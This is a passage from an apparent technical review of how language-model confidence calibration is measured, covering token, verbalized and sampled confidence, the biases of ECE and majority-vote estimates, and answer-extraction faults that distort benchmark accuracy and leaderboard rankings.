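The average token confidence rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. It was below the accuracy in 18 of 20 settings in the bare context, and above it in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. The average ECE of the token confidence does not show this change, because it was nearly the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308).

Because ECE ignores the direction of an error, a context that makes a model underconfident can have nearly the same average ECE as one that makes it overconfident. Suppose a model answers a set of questions with 70% accuracy, and its confidence errs in the same direction in every group of answers. At the two average confidence levels, the ECE would be 0.55 in the bare context and 0.03 in the "Guess:" slot. On a harder set with 20% accuracy, it would be 0.05 and 0.53. The ECE differs between contexts by about 0.5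 on each set, but the averages over both sets are 0.30 and 0.28.

The two contexts give the same ECE at the accuracy $a$ where

$$a-0.149=0.732-a,\qquad a\approx0.44.$$

The "Guess:" slot should give the lower error above that accuracy, and the bare context should give the lower error below it. The results roughly agree, since token confidence was better calibrated in the "Guess:" slot in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50% and in none of the settings below 50%. An evaluator could therefore make the same model look better or worse calibrated by changing question difficulty and context together.

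### The instruction matters more than the position

The "Guess:" slot differs from the bare context in several ways. To separate them, Kim and Kang built up the prompt in steps, including an instruction to give only a short guess, without a probability. In the table, a positive AUROC gap means verbalized confidence ranks the answers better.

| Context | AUROC gap |
|---|---|
| Bare context | +0.134 |
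| "Answer:" slot | +0.153 |
| Request for a short guess, then "Answer:" | −0.019 |
| Full confidence prompt, then "Guess:" | −0.055 |

Moving the word "Answer:" from the message to the reply made little difference. Asking for a short guess accounted for most of the shift, and asking for a probability added less. The ECE gap also changed less on average when "Answer:" moved (0.031) than when the instruction changed (0.175).

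A likely reason is that a chat model often answers a plain question in a sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The probability that the reply begins with "Canberra" can then be low even if the model would name no other city. In the bare context, that probability then reflects both the expected form of the reply and the model's confidence in the fact. Asking for a short guess removes much of this problem.

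An evaluator who wants to score one-word answers has good reason to ask for them. Starting from the context that includes this request, switching to the "Guess:" slot changed the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the better signal did not definitely change in any setting. These figures are probably a better estimate than 0.287 of how much two careful evaluators' results would differ. But omitting the request for a probability does not by itself make a prompt neutral. The "Answer:" slot and the short-guess context both omit it, and the better signal still differed between them in four settings under ECE and three under AUROC.

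The models chose the most probable token at each step, so an answer written in the "Guess:" slot tends to have a high probability there whether it is right or wrong. Kim and Kang checked for this bias with a second set of answers, which the same models gave when asked only for a short guess. The token confidence of the two sets differed by 0.008 on average in the bare context, but in the "Guess:" slot, the answers that came from that slot scored 0.187 higher.

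Taking the token probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own causes a larger distortion. In the "Guess:" slot, this lowered token confidence by 0.458 on average and changed the ECE gap by 0.224, while in the bare context the changes were 0.048 and 0.054. The evaluator still grades the model's own answer, and so compares confidence in the reference answer with the correctness of the model's answer.

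### Grading, combining tokens and grouping answers

Kim and Kang also replaced the containment rule with exact match, which changed the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot. The difference comes from the direction of the errors.

Suppose exact match lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. The models' stated confidence is too high, so its ECE rises by about 0.09. Token confidence in the bare context is too low, so its ECE falls by about 0.09, and the gap between the two ECEs grows by about 0.18. In the "Guess:" slot, both confidence scores are too high, so both ECEs rise by about 0.09 and the gap does not change, even though each score is less well calibrated. This example does not show how a judge would have marked the answers.

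The evaluator must also decide how to combine the tokens of an answer. Some evaluators use only the first token, which would give the two-token "Canberra" in the earlier example a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.60. With lettered options, there is only one token to score, and the evaluator instead chooses whether to rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to one. The table's figure for how tokens are combined comes from an earlier version of the study, which Kim and Kang posted as *Asking Is Not Enough*. It covered three of the five models and the base versions of those three.

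| Choice | Average change in the ECE gap |
|---|---|
| Context, from bare to "Guess:" slot | 0.287 |
| Correctness rule, from containment to exact match | 0.181 in the bare context, 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot |
| Token aggregation, from geometric mean to first token | 0.11 (earlier version) |
| ECE estimator, from ten equal-width groups to methods without groups | 0.005 to 0.027 |

The estimator matters least here, but a difference of 0.027 is not always negligible. Dai and Wang attributed an improvement of about that size to the 0–20 scale.

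### Confidence in answers that the models did not write

Verbalized confidence stays fixed in the main experiment. To test whether it is the more reliable of the two measures, Kim and Kang placed an answer of their own choosing after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from. When they put in the model's own answer, its confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the procedure itself had little effect.

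The supplied answer was either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. If no other model had been wrong, they supplied the answer to an unrelated question. The earlier version gives these averages for three models, over 11,916 cases:

| Answer after "Guess:" | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer, right | 0.908 |
| Model's own answer, wrong | 0.807 |
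| Reference answer | 0.832 |
| Another model's wrong answer | 0.783 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.240 |

The models easily rejected answers of the wrong kind, but they barely distinguished a right answer from a plausible wrong one, giving the reference answer only 0.021 more confidence on the same question. When a model had originally been wrong, it gave the reference answer 0.010 less confidence than its own wrong answer.

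The model also assigned 0.055 more confidence to its own answer than to the reference when both were correct but written differently. The difference disappeared when the two texts were identical.

This was a hard test because the wrong answers had already fooled a model of similar size. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, did somewhat better, with average confidence of 0.799 for reference answers and 0.705 for plausible wrong ones. Even so, evaluators cannot assume that a model's confidence in a supplied answer equals the confidence it would have stated in its own answer.

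### How the context effect compares with differences between models

Comparing 0.287 with 0.304 shows how the effect of context compares with the gap between two kinds of confidence in the same model. It doesn't show how the effect of context compares with the difference between models, and the current version has no table of ECE for each of the five models that would make this possible. The earlier version lists the ECE gap for each of its three instruction-tuned models. In each cell below, the first number is the gap after a bare question and the second is the gap after the confidence prompt. A negative number means that verbalized confidence had the lower ECE.

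| Questions | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.023, −0.297 | +0.083, −0.321 | +0.023, −0.187 |
| SciQ | +0.047, −0.172 | +0.098, −0.076 | −0.003, −0.280 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.244, +0.147 | −0.113, +0.443 | −0.189, +0.301 |
| MMLU | −0.034, +0.366 | +0.054, +0.429 | −0.047, +0.379 |

Changing the context moved the gap by 0.35 on average. On the same questions, the highest and lowest models differed by an average of 0.11 after the bare question and 0.17 after the confidence prompt, so for these models the context mattered two to three times as much as the choice of model. All three models moved the same way on each question set, so the direction of the shift depended on the questions.

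The earlier version's tally seems to support that conclusion less, with an average effect of 0.37 for model family and 0.28 for context. But the tally includes three base models, two of which often failed to follow the requested format, with parse rates between 0.11 and 0.57. The gaps for the Mistral base model ran from 0.68 to 0.95, and those figures probably reflect the format failures more than any difference in calibration.

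Larger models did not escape the effect. The current version finds it in Qwen2.5 at 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and in Ministral-3-14B. The earlier version put the average shift in the gap at 0.37, 0.38 and 0.41 for the three Qwen models, in order of size. It also lists the ratio $\rho$ of the verbalized ECE to the token ECE after a bare question, which is enough to recover the token ECE itself:

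$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{tok}}=\frac{g}{\rho-1}.$$

On SciQ, this gives a token ECE of about 0.3 for all three sizes after the bare question, and between about 0.65 and 0.72 after the confidence prompt. The model effect in the bare context is around 0.02, and the pipeline effect is between 0.34 and 0.43. On TruthfulQA, the models differed more, from about 0.69 to 0.82, but the prompt lowered each value by at least 0.4. The three sizes belong to one model family, so they are likely to resemble each other more than unrelated models do. The 72-billion version also answered only 250 questions from each of these two sets.

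The direction of the context effect reversed between versions of the paper, but its size has held up better. In the earlier version, reading the token confidence after the confidence prompt lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.196 across twelve combinations of model and question set. In the current version, it raises the AUROC in all twelve. The scoring must have changed between the versions, possibly in how it handles the marker before the answer. If a model would normally write "Guess:" first and the evaluator puts "Canberra" in that place, the probability of "Canberra" will be very low. The earlier tables are therefore useful for judging how large the effect can be, but not for deciding which context helps.

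### The dispute over verbalized and token confidence

Kim and Kang examined a disagreement that began when Tian and colleagues reported that chat models' stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than their underlying ones, often with half the ECE. On TriviaQA, for example, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for its stated confidence and 0.078 for its underlying probabilities. The advantage was less general when models gave a single guess. On SciQ, GPT-4's stated confidence then had only a slightly lower ECE (0.201 against 0.219), and Claude 2's had a higher one (0.204 against 0.181).

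That study compared verbalized confidence with sampled confidence. The commercial models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer appeared. The result therefore cannot show how verbalized confidence compares with token confidence.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion using token probabilities. They asked four models questions from Natural Questions, a set based on Google searches, and had the models label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". They also assigned the same labels based on token confidence, using the cutoff that worked best on a fifth of the questions. On the remaining questions, they measured how often each type of label matched the outcome, meaning "certain" for a right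 answer and "uncertain" for a wrong one. For Llama 2 7B, the model's own labels matched 45% of the time and the token-based labels matched 73% of the time.

Much of that advantage comes from the cutoff. Llama 2 was right only 30% of the time, so labeling every answer "uncertain" would have matched the outcome in 70% of cases, nearly as often as the token confidence did. The GPT-3.5-turbo results are better evidence that the token probabilities contained useful information. The model's own label matched the outcome in 53% of cases and the token label in 67%, while labeling every answer "uncertain" would have matched in 58%. But the model's own label had no adjustment comparable to the cutoff. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the token method needs questions of the same kind to set the cutoff, and the best cutoff varied considerably between question sets.

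The context could explain part of the disagreement. Ni and colleagues read token probabilities under a prompt that also asked for certainty, while Tian and colleagues sampled answers without asking for it. In the Seoul experiment, verbalized confidence had the better AUROC in the bare context and token confidence did in the "Guess:" slot, which matches the two papers' conclusions. The ECE results do not fit this explanation, because token confidence had the lower average ECE in both contexts. In the earlier version, verbalized confidence did not come close to halving the ECE of token confidence in any of the twelve instruction-tuned settings.

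How verbalized and token confidence compare can also depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a version of MMLU in African languages. In those languages, the ECE was 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, while in English the two were about equal. The prompts for the two measures led to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions. The difference in ECE remained on the questions where the chosen options matched, so differing answers do not explain it.

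Experiments on the internals of models give a reason to expect such differences. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered a model's internal activity at the last token before the answer, where the model produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. This had no detectable effect on the confidence the model then stated. The same alterations just after the answer had a substantial effect, which suggests that the model assesses the finished answer separately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that activity before the answer in Gemma 3 27B predicts both kinds of confidence, but largely through separate information. The two findings are compatible, since activity can carry information about stated confidence without causing it.

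The more useful measure therefore depends on who needs it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that users rely on what a model writes, while token confidence matters for analyzing models and for systems that withhold doubtful answers. When comparing the two measures, Kim and Kang recommend reporting which answer the model rated, which answer received the token score, what text preceded it, how the token probabilities were combined, and which correctness rule and ECE estimator were used. They also reviewed twelve published comparisons and initially counted seven that fully stated the text before the answer and the answer's position. They later found the missing details for an eighth in an appendix.

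## Confidence from repeated answers: how samples are combined

To compute sampled confidence, an evaluator draws several replies, groups those that give the same answer, and reports the largest group's share of the replies. Choices at each step can change the measured calibration.

The number of replies limits how fine the confidence scale is. If a model gives only two different answers to a question, five replies can produce only a confidence of 0.6, 0.8 or 1. More replies give a finer scale but require proportionally more computation.

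Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable tokens, affects sampled confidence more directly. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 0 every reply is the same. With enough replies, accuracy barely changes because the favored answer stays the same, but the sampled confidence rises from about 0.70 to 1.

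The grouping rule can change the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose that of ten replies, three read "Canberra", three read "Canberra, ACT" and four read "Sydney". Grouping by exact text selects "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.4, while grouping by meaning selects "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.6.

The evaluator also decides whether to treat refusals as their own group or exclude them from the total, and whether to score only the winning answer or every reply.

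In their early test on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and grouped the replies by matching text. About a third of the reference answers are dates, and text matching can treat "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers. This lowers the measured confidence of any model that varies its wording, so o1-preview's close match between frequency and accuracy may be partly due to the grouping rule. The way confidence was measured affected its level more than it affected the comparison between models. By both stated confidence and answer frequency, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini.

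### Why the winner's share is too high

Picking the largest group and then reporting its share introduces a bias. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, and the evaluator draws five replies. The replies split 5–0 with probability 2/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32, and 3–2 with probability 20/32. The average share of the winning answer is

$$\tfrac{2}{32}\times1+\tfrac{10}{32}\times0.8+\tfrac{20}{32}\times0.6=0.6875.$$

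The evaluator reports an average confidence of 0.69 in an answer whose true probability is 0.5. If one of the two answers is right, the more frequent answer is right half the time, so the model looks overconfident by 0.19. The bias arises because chance determines which answer is more frequent, and the evaluator then uses the same replies to estimate confidence in it.

The bias shrinks slowly as the number of replies grows. When two answers are equally likely, the average share of the most common answer is 0.62 with ten replies, 0.56 with 50 and 0.54 with 100. The bias almost disappears when one answer is much more likely than the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average share with five replies is 0.902.

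An evaluator can avoid the bias by picking the winner from one set of replies and measuring its share in another. For the even split, the average share in the new replies is 0.5. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, compare the two approaches under the name Sem-ECE. Let $\hat\pi_N(k)$ be the share of answer $k$ in a set of replies $N$, and let $\hat z_N$ be the most frequent answer in that set. With a separate set $E$, the two confidence values are

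$$\hat c_1=\max_k\hat\pi_N(k),\qquad \hat c_2=\hat\pi_E(\hat z_N).$$

The same-sample estimate $\hat c_1$ is too high on average. The held-out estimate $\hat c_2$ is correct on average for the answer the evaluator picked, but that may not be the model's most probable answer. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and each set has five replies. The same-sample estimate averages 0.70, which is 0.10 above the top answer's probability. The evaluator picks the less probable answer 32% of the time, so the held-out estimate averages $0.68\times0.6+0.32\times0.4\approx0.54$, which is 0.06 below the top answer's probability.

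Both errors shrink as the number of replies grows, and both nearly vanish when one answer is far ahead. Wang, Xiao and colleagues prove that held-out scoring gives an overconfident model a lower ECE on close questions if there are enough replies and sampling noise rarely moves a question into another confidence group. For an underconfident model, a lower confidence value would generally increase ECE.

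The lower of two ECE estimates can be further from the value that unlimited sampling would give. With 50 replies for picking the winner, the held-out ECE is closer to that value than the same-sample ECE is when the two leading answers are less than about nine percentage points apart. At somewhat larger margins, the held-out ECE is still lower than the same-sample ECE but further from that value.

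Held-out scoring also doesn't remove random variation. On a test of only even splits, with five replies in each set, the held-out shares would range from 0 to 1, while accuracy would be 50% at every share. If each possible share has its own group, the ECE is 0.19 under both methods, even though the held-out confidence is right on average. With only a few replies, the correction therefore can't be relied on to fix the ECE.

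### Five commercial models, measured in words and by repetition

Wang, Xiao and colleagues collected 50 replies per question from five commercial models. The questions came from SimpleQA, from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard set of expert questions, and from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. GPT-5.4, one of the five models, also grouped the replies by meaning. The same-sample estimate used all 50 replies, while the held-out estimate used 25 to pick the answer and 25 to score it, averaged over ten random splits. The verbalized confidence was the average of the percentages stated in the replies. These are the ECE values, with held-out scoring for sampled confidence:

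| Model | SimpleQA, verbalized | SimpleQA, sampled | HLE, verbalized | HLE, sampled | PopQA, verbalized | PopQA, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

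Held-out scoring gave a lower ECE than same-sample scoring in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, so with 50 replies the selection bias matters little when comparing these models.

The choice between verbalized and sampled confidence matters far more, and it affected ECE about as much as the choice of model did. Switching between the two measures changed a model's ECE by an average of 0.21 on SimpleQA, 0.16 on HLE and 0.10 on PopQA. The average difference in ECE between two of the five models was 0.21 on SimpleQA, 0.17 on HLE and about 0.10 on PopQA with verbalized confidence, and 0.17, 0.12 and about 0.10 with sampled confidence.

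On SimpleQA, the ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reversed depending on how confidence was measured. Claude had by far the lowest ECE for verbalized confidence, but GPT-5.4 was much better calibrated by sampled confidence. Claude's winning answers had an average share of 0.835 in the same-sample estimate, but only 48% of them were right. The percentages Claude stated were closer to its accuracy than these shares were.

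Some of the advantage of sampled confidence over verbalized confidence may come from the scoring. The evaluation counted a reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident, which raises the verbalized ECE of an overconfident model. It also averaged the stated percentages over all replies, including those that disagreed with the winning answer. PopQA had 499 questions for Claude and nearly 2,000 for GPT-5.4, while SimpleQA had about 4,300 for each model, so the SimpleQA reversal is the more reliable one.

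### Four methods on the same long responses

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence methods on the same saved responses, so differences in the generated text could not affect the comparison. The researchers collected 685,000 responses from 12 open-weight models, ten per prompt. The questions included some from GSM8k and from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. For multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned about each option separately and then judged it correct or incorrect.

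Two of the methods asked the model about its finished answer, either for a probability in words or for P(True). Sampled confidence counted how many of the ten responses agreed. The fourth method, claim-conditioned probability, used token probabilities. At each token, a separate language model checked which likely alternatives would keep the meaning and which would contradict it. The method computed the share of probability on those that kept the meaning, then multiplied these shares over the whole response.

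Sampled confidence tracked accuracy best. Verbalized scores clustered on a few high values and had no meaningful relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. P(True) was close to 1 for most responses in several models and was equally uninformative. Claim-conditioned probability failed because it multiplies the tokens' shares. Even if every token had a share of 0.99, a response of 500 tokens would score less than 0.01, and many of these responses were longer.

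Whether confidence tracked accuracy seems to have depended more on the method than on the model. Sampled confidence did well across the models. The clearest difference between models was in verbalized confidence, where OpenAI's gpt-oss models did better than the others on hard questions. Müller and colleagues plot the ECE values for each method instead of listing them, so the results cannot be compared in ECE points in the same way. They also warn against relying on ECE alone.

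Müller and colleagues scored every response, not only the winning answer, which may favor sampled confidence somewhat. If nine of ten responses agree, those nine get a confidence of 0.9 and the odd one gets 0.1. When the majority is usually right, this adds many wrong responses with low confidence, which scoring only the winning answer would leave out. The other methods have to give the odd response low confidence without comparing it with the rest.

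Measured confidence also depends on whether a response counts as agreeing with itself. The formula in the paper's appendix excludes the response being scored and divides by nine, but the listed confidence values run from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which implies that each response was counted as agreeing with itself. For a model that gives two answers equally often, the average confidence over ten responses is 0.50 if the scored response is excluded and 0.55 if it is included.

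Müller and colleagues did not test other temperatures, arguing that temperature mainly changes how much the responses vary and not the structure of the scores. That argument is weak for sampled confidence, because the method measures that variation. Their finding that sampled confidence beats the other methods may well hold at other temperatures, but the method's ECE would probably change.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

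Repeating a question measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* with 265,000 replies from three GPT-4.1 models. Each time a participant ran a question, the study drew 50 replies. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed in 77% of runs. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs.

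The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions (52% against 48%). Its ECE was also lower (0.30 against 0.41), because its replies agreed less often. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. Changing the model therefore affected ECE slightly more (0.11) than changing the prompt did (0.08).

Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent choice had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. An evaluator who draws all the replies with the options in one order will count a preference for a letter as confidence in an answer. Shuffling the options between replies would expose some of this preference, but would not help with a mistaken belief about the subject.

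Different models can also share errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they picked the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. The results were similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 but less certain for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these questions may have a faulty answer key, so some of the shared errors may not be the models' mistakes. Still, agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

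Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalyzed Ding's data to find out why a model's replies agree on wrong answers. They used other runs of each question to estimate how often a model gives each answer, then simulated independent replies with those probabilities. They compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in runs where the majority was wrong. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. For five open-weight models tested under a different procedure, it reproduced almost all of the agreement.

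When replies agree on a wrong answer on GPQA, the cause is therefore usually a stable preference for that answer to that particular question. Collecting more replies only measures this preference more precisely. The analysis cannot identify the source of the preference, which may or may not be a bias in the training data.

Current models can be so consistent that sampled confidence carries almost no information. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 77 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of them. Its accuracy was also 97.4%, and it repeated its few errors in all five replies. The ECE would be only about 0.03, but an evaluator could not use the sampled confidence to find the errors.

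Verbalized confidence did no better than sampled confidence when Ding compared three measures for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The ECE was 0.30 for sampled confidence, 0.32 for verbalized confidence and 0.39 for P(True). Sampled confidence also had the strongest correlation with correctness, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The verbalized figures cover only the 39 questions with a readable value.

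### Disagreement between right answers

Sampled confidence can also be too low. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 replies, six are acetaminophen, twelve are ibuprofen, and two are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but the largest group has a share of only 0.6. (The paper's illustration shows 0.3, which is the share of acetaminophen.)

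To measure the effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, so widening the range of years adds right answers while the kind of knowledge stays the same. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Right answers | Accuracy | Sampled confidence | Verbalized confidence |
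|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

On questions with one right answer, the average sampled confidence was 3 points above the accuracy. On questions with six, it was 26 points below, which means an ECE of at least 0.26. Verbalized confidence was much too high throughout, but the gap between it and accuracy shrank from 47 points to 31. Sampled confidence would therefore show a far larger advantage over verbalized confidence in an evaluation that used only questions with one right answer than in one that used questions with six.

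The effect also depends on the model. As the number of right answers to a question rose from one to six, sampled confidence fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but by only 5.6 points for the 8-billion version. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model knowing more of the right answers and alternating between them. Sampled confidence can therefore make the more knowledgeable model look less sure on questions with several right answers.

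Sampled confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence did. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of sampled confidence fell from 0.80 on questions with one right answer to 0.75 on the full mixture, while verbalized confidence fell from 0.58 to 0.56. Much of the problem is therefore the level of confidence, which affects ECE and any fixed threshold.

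Wang, Ni and colleagues add up the token-based probabilities of the sampled responses, which are low when the model has no strong candidates. Adding up the groups' shares would not help, because they total 1 for every question. Summing the probabilities raised the AUROC on the full mixture slightly, to 0.77. But the sum measures confidence in the model's answers to the question as a whole. Someone who has received the reply "ibuprofen" may want to know how likely that answer is to be right, and the sum would be the same for a wrong reply to the same question.

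## An audit of small open models that found faults in its own scoring

Karmakar and Chatterjee audited several steps in evaluation, including how evaluators extract answers from a model's output. In the December 2026 revision of their paper, they correct their own account of the extraction rule. They tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and the topic of news items (AG News). They also answered school science questions with four options (ARC-Challenge) and harder exam questions with up to ten (MMLU-Pro).

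Every question came with five prompts: a plain request, a version with the instruction rearranged, one with three solved examples, one with no explicit instruction, and one that changed the output format. For the science and exam questions, the last of these asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each combination of model, benchmark and prompt forms a cell of 500 questions, which are the same across models and prompts. The main calibration results cover 125 cells from five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

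### Right answers in the wrong place

On ARC-Challenge, the five models averaged between 0.705 and 0.897 accuracy over the four prompts that did not ask for reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, their measured accuracy fell to between 0.098 and 0.198. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so a result this low for every model suggests a fault in the scoring.

The scoring rule accepted an answer only if the output, or its last non-empty line, began with the right letter. The prompt asked for the letter on the last line, but the models typically opened with a word such as "Looking" or "Let" and ended in prose. A reply that closed with "So the correct answer is C" counted as wrong even when C was right. Some of the few correct marks may have been accidents, because an output that opens with "Based on" begins with B.

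The first version of the paper described a different rule from the one Karmakar and Chatterjee used for scoring. The described rule takes the first character if it is a valid letter and otherwise searches the lines from the end for a letter standing alone. The revision reports both rules. On the same text, the described rule gives accuracies of 0.472 to 0.712, and no model falls below chance.

The audit also tested two repairs to its scoring. One searches the stored text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" and, if it finds none, looks for a lone letter near the end. The other adds "Final answer:" to the end of the model's reasoning and restricts the model's next output to A, B, C or D.

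| Model | Accuracy, other four prompts | Step by step, original rule | Phrase search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |

On average across the models, the phrase search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy, and forcing the model to write a letter recovered 102.0%. The step-by-step prompt therefore barely changed how many questions the models got right. The original rule also got the models' ranking wrong, placing Gemma first and Qwen second to last, while Qwen ranks first when the model has to write a letter.

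The phrase search tests the scoring more directly because it changes only how the text is read. Forcing a letter also gives the model another turn, which helps if the 256-token limit cut off its reasoning. The two methods differed on Qwen, which sometimes kept repeating a letter or hit the limit. In those cases, the phrase search picked up an early letter instead of the model's conclusion.

### How misread answers look like overconfidence

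A scoring fault of this kind lowers accuracy and leaves the confidence values alone. Suppose a model's true accuracy is $a$, its average confidence is $\bar p$, and the scoring rule recognizes a share $r$ of the right answers without ever accepting a wrong one. The measured accuracy is $ra$, and the measured overconfidence is

$$\bar p-ra=(\bar p-a)+(1-r)a.$$

The term $(1-r)a$ comes entirely from the scorer. If each model's average confidence equalled its accuracy in the forced-letter column, the original rule would make Qwen look overconfident by $0.896-0.104=0.79$ and Gemma by $0.786-0.198=0.59$, and the ECE would be at least that large. The more accurate model looks worse because it has more right answers that the rule can mark wrong.

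Misreading also damages AUROC. Take a model with a true accuracy of 0.80 and a true AUROC of 0.80, and let the scorer miss right answers at random until the measured accuracy is 0.14. Of every 86 answers marked wrong, 66 are really right, and their confidence is no lower than that of the answers marked right. The measured AUROC falls to

$$\frac{66\times0.5+20\times0.8}{86}\approx0.57.$$

Recalibrating the model on these marks would hide the problem. It would lower the model's confidence to about 14% and make the measured ECE small, but the model would be badly underconfident.

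Scoring faults can also make results look too good. Some of the eleven small models in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) favored particular answer positions, and the order of the options in the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA inflated their accuracy. This makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is, and people are slower to suspect a good result than one below chance.

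### Larger models and public leaderboards

Pattern-based scoring can lower the measured accuracy of a large model more than that of a small one, even though small models follow instructions less well. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) scored 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" and compared a pattern-based scorer with labels from a language model that had agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, using the pattern-based scorer instead of those labels lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points, while Gemma-3 4B lost nothing and rose six places.

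Qwen-3 32B lost 23.3 points when the scorer compared the text it had extracted with the reference, and only 0.5 points from outputs in which the scorer found no answer. A scorer can therefore have a high extraction rate and still mark answers incorrectly.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, had the same weakness for months. It required answers to its mathematics problems to end in a fixed sentence, and users noticed that some models scored far below their developers' figures. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 submitted models with a more flexible program, which also handled equivalent expressions better. The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points, but the scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled because those models usually put the answer in a LaTeX box that the old program could not read. The top four places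 on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, while some models further down moved by 200 places or more.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) has the most extreme figures. The prompt asked Qwen3-8B to put its answer after "Answer:" on the last line, but the model mostly used a LaTeX box instead. A scorer that looked only for the requested line gave it 18.55% accuracy on a set of 500 math problems. Reading the box as well raised that to 78.15%, and also accepting mathematically equivalent forms raised it to 96.35%. If the model had stated 96% confidence on every problem, it would have looked almost perfectly calibrated under the last scorer and overconfident by about 77 points under the first.

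The post then compares this model with a version trained to reason more briefly, which had also learned to write its answers in a plainer format. Training raised measured accuracy from 18.55% to 84.97% under the narrowest scorer, but lowered it from 96.35% to 93.00% under the most lenient of the three. Most of that loss also seems to be an extraction fault, since a further pass to extract answers from plain "Answer:" lines adds 3.23 points for the trained version and at most 0.73 for the original.

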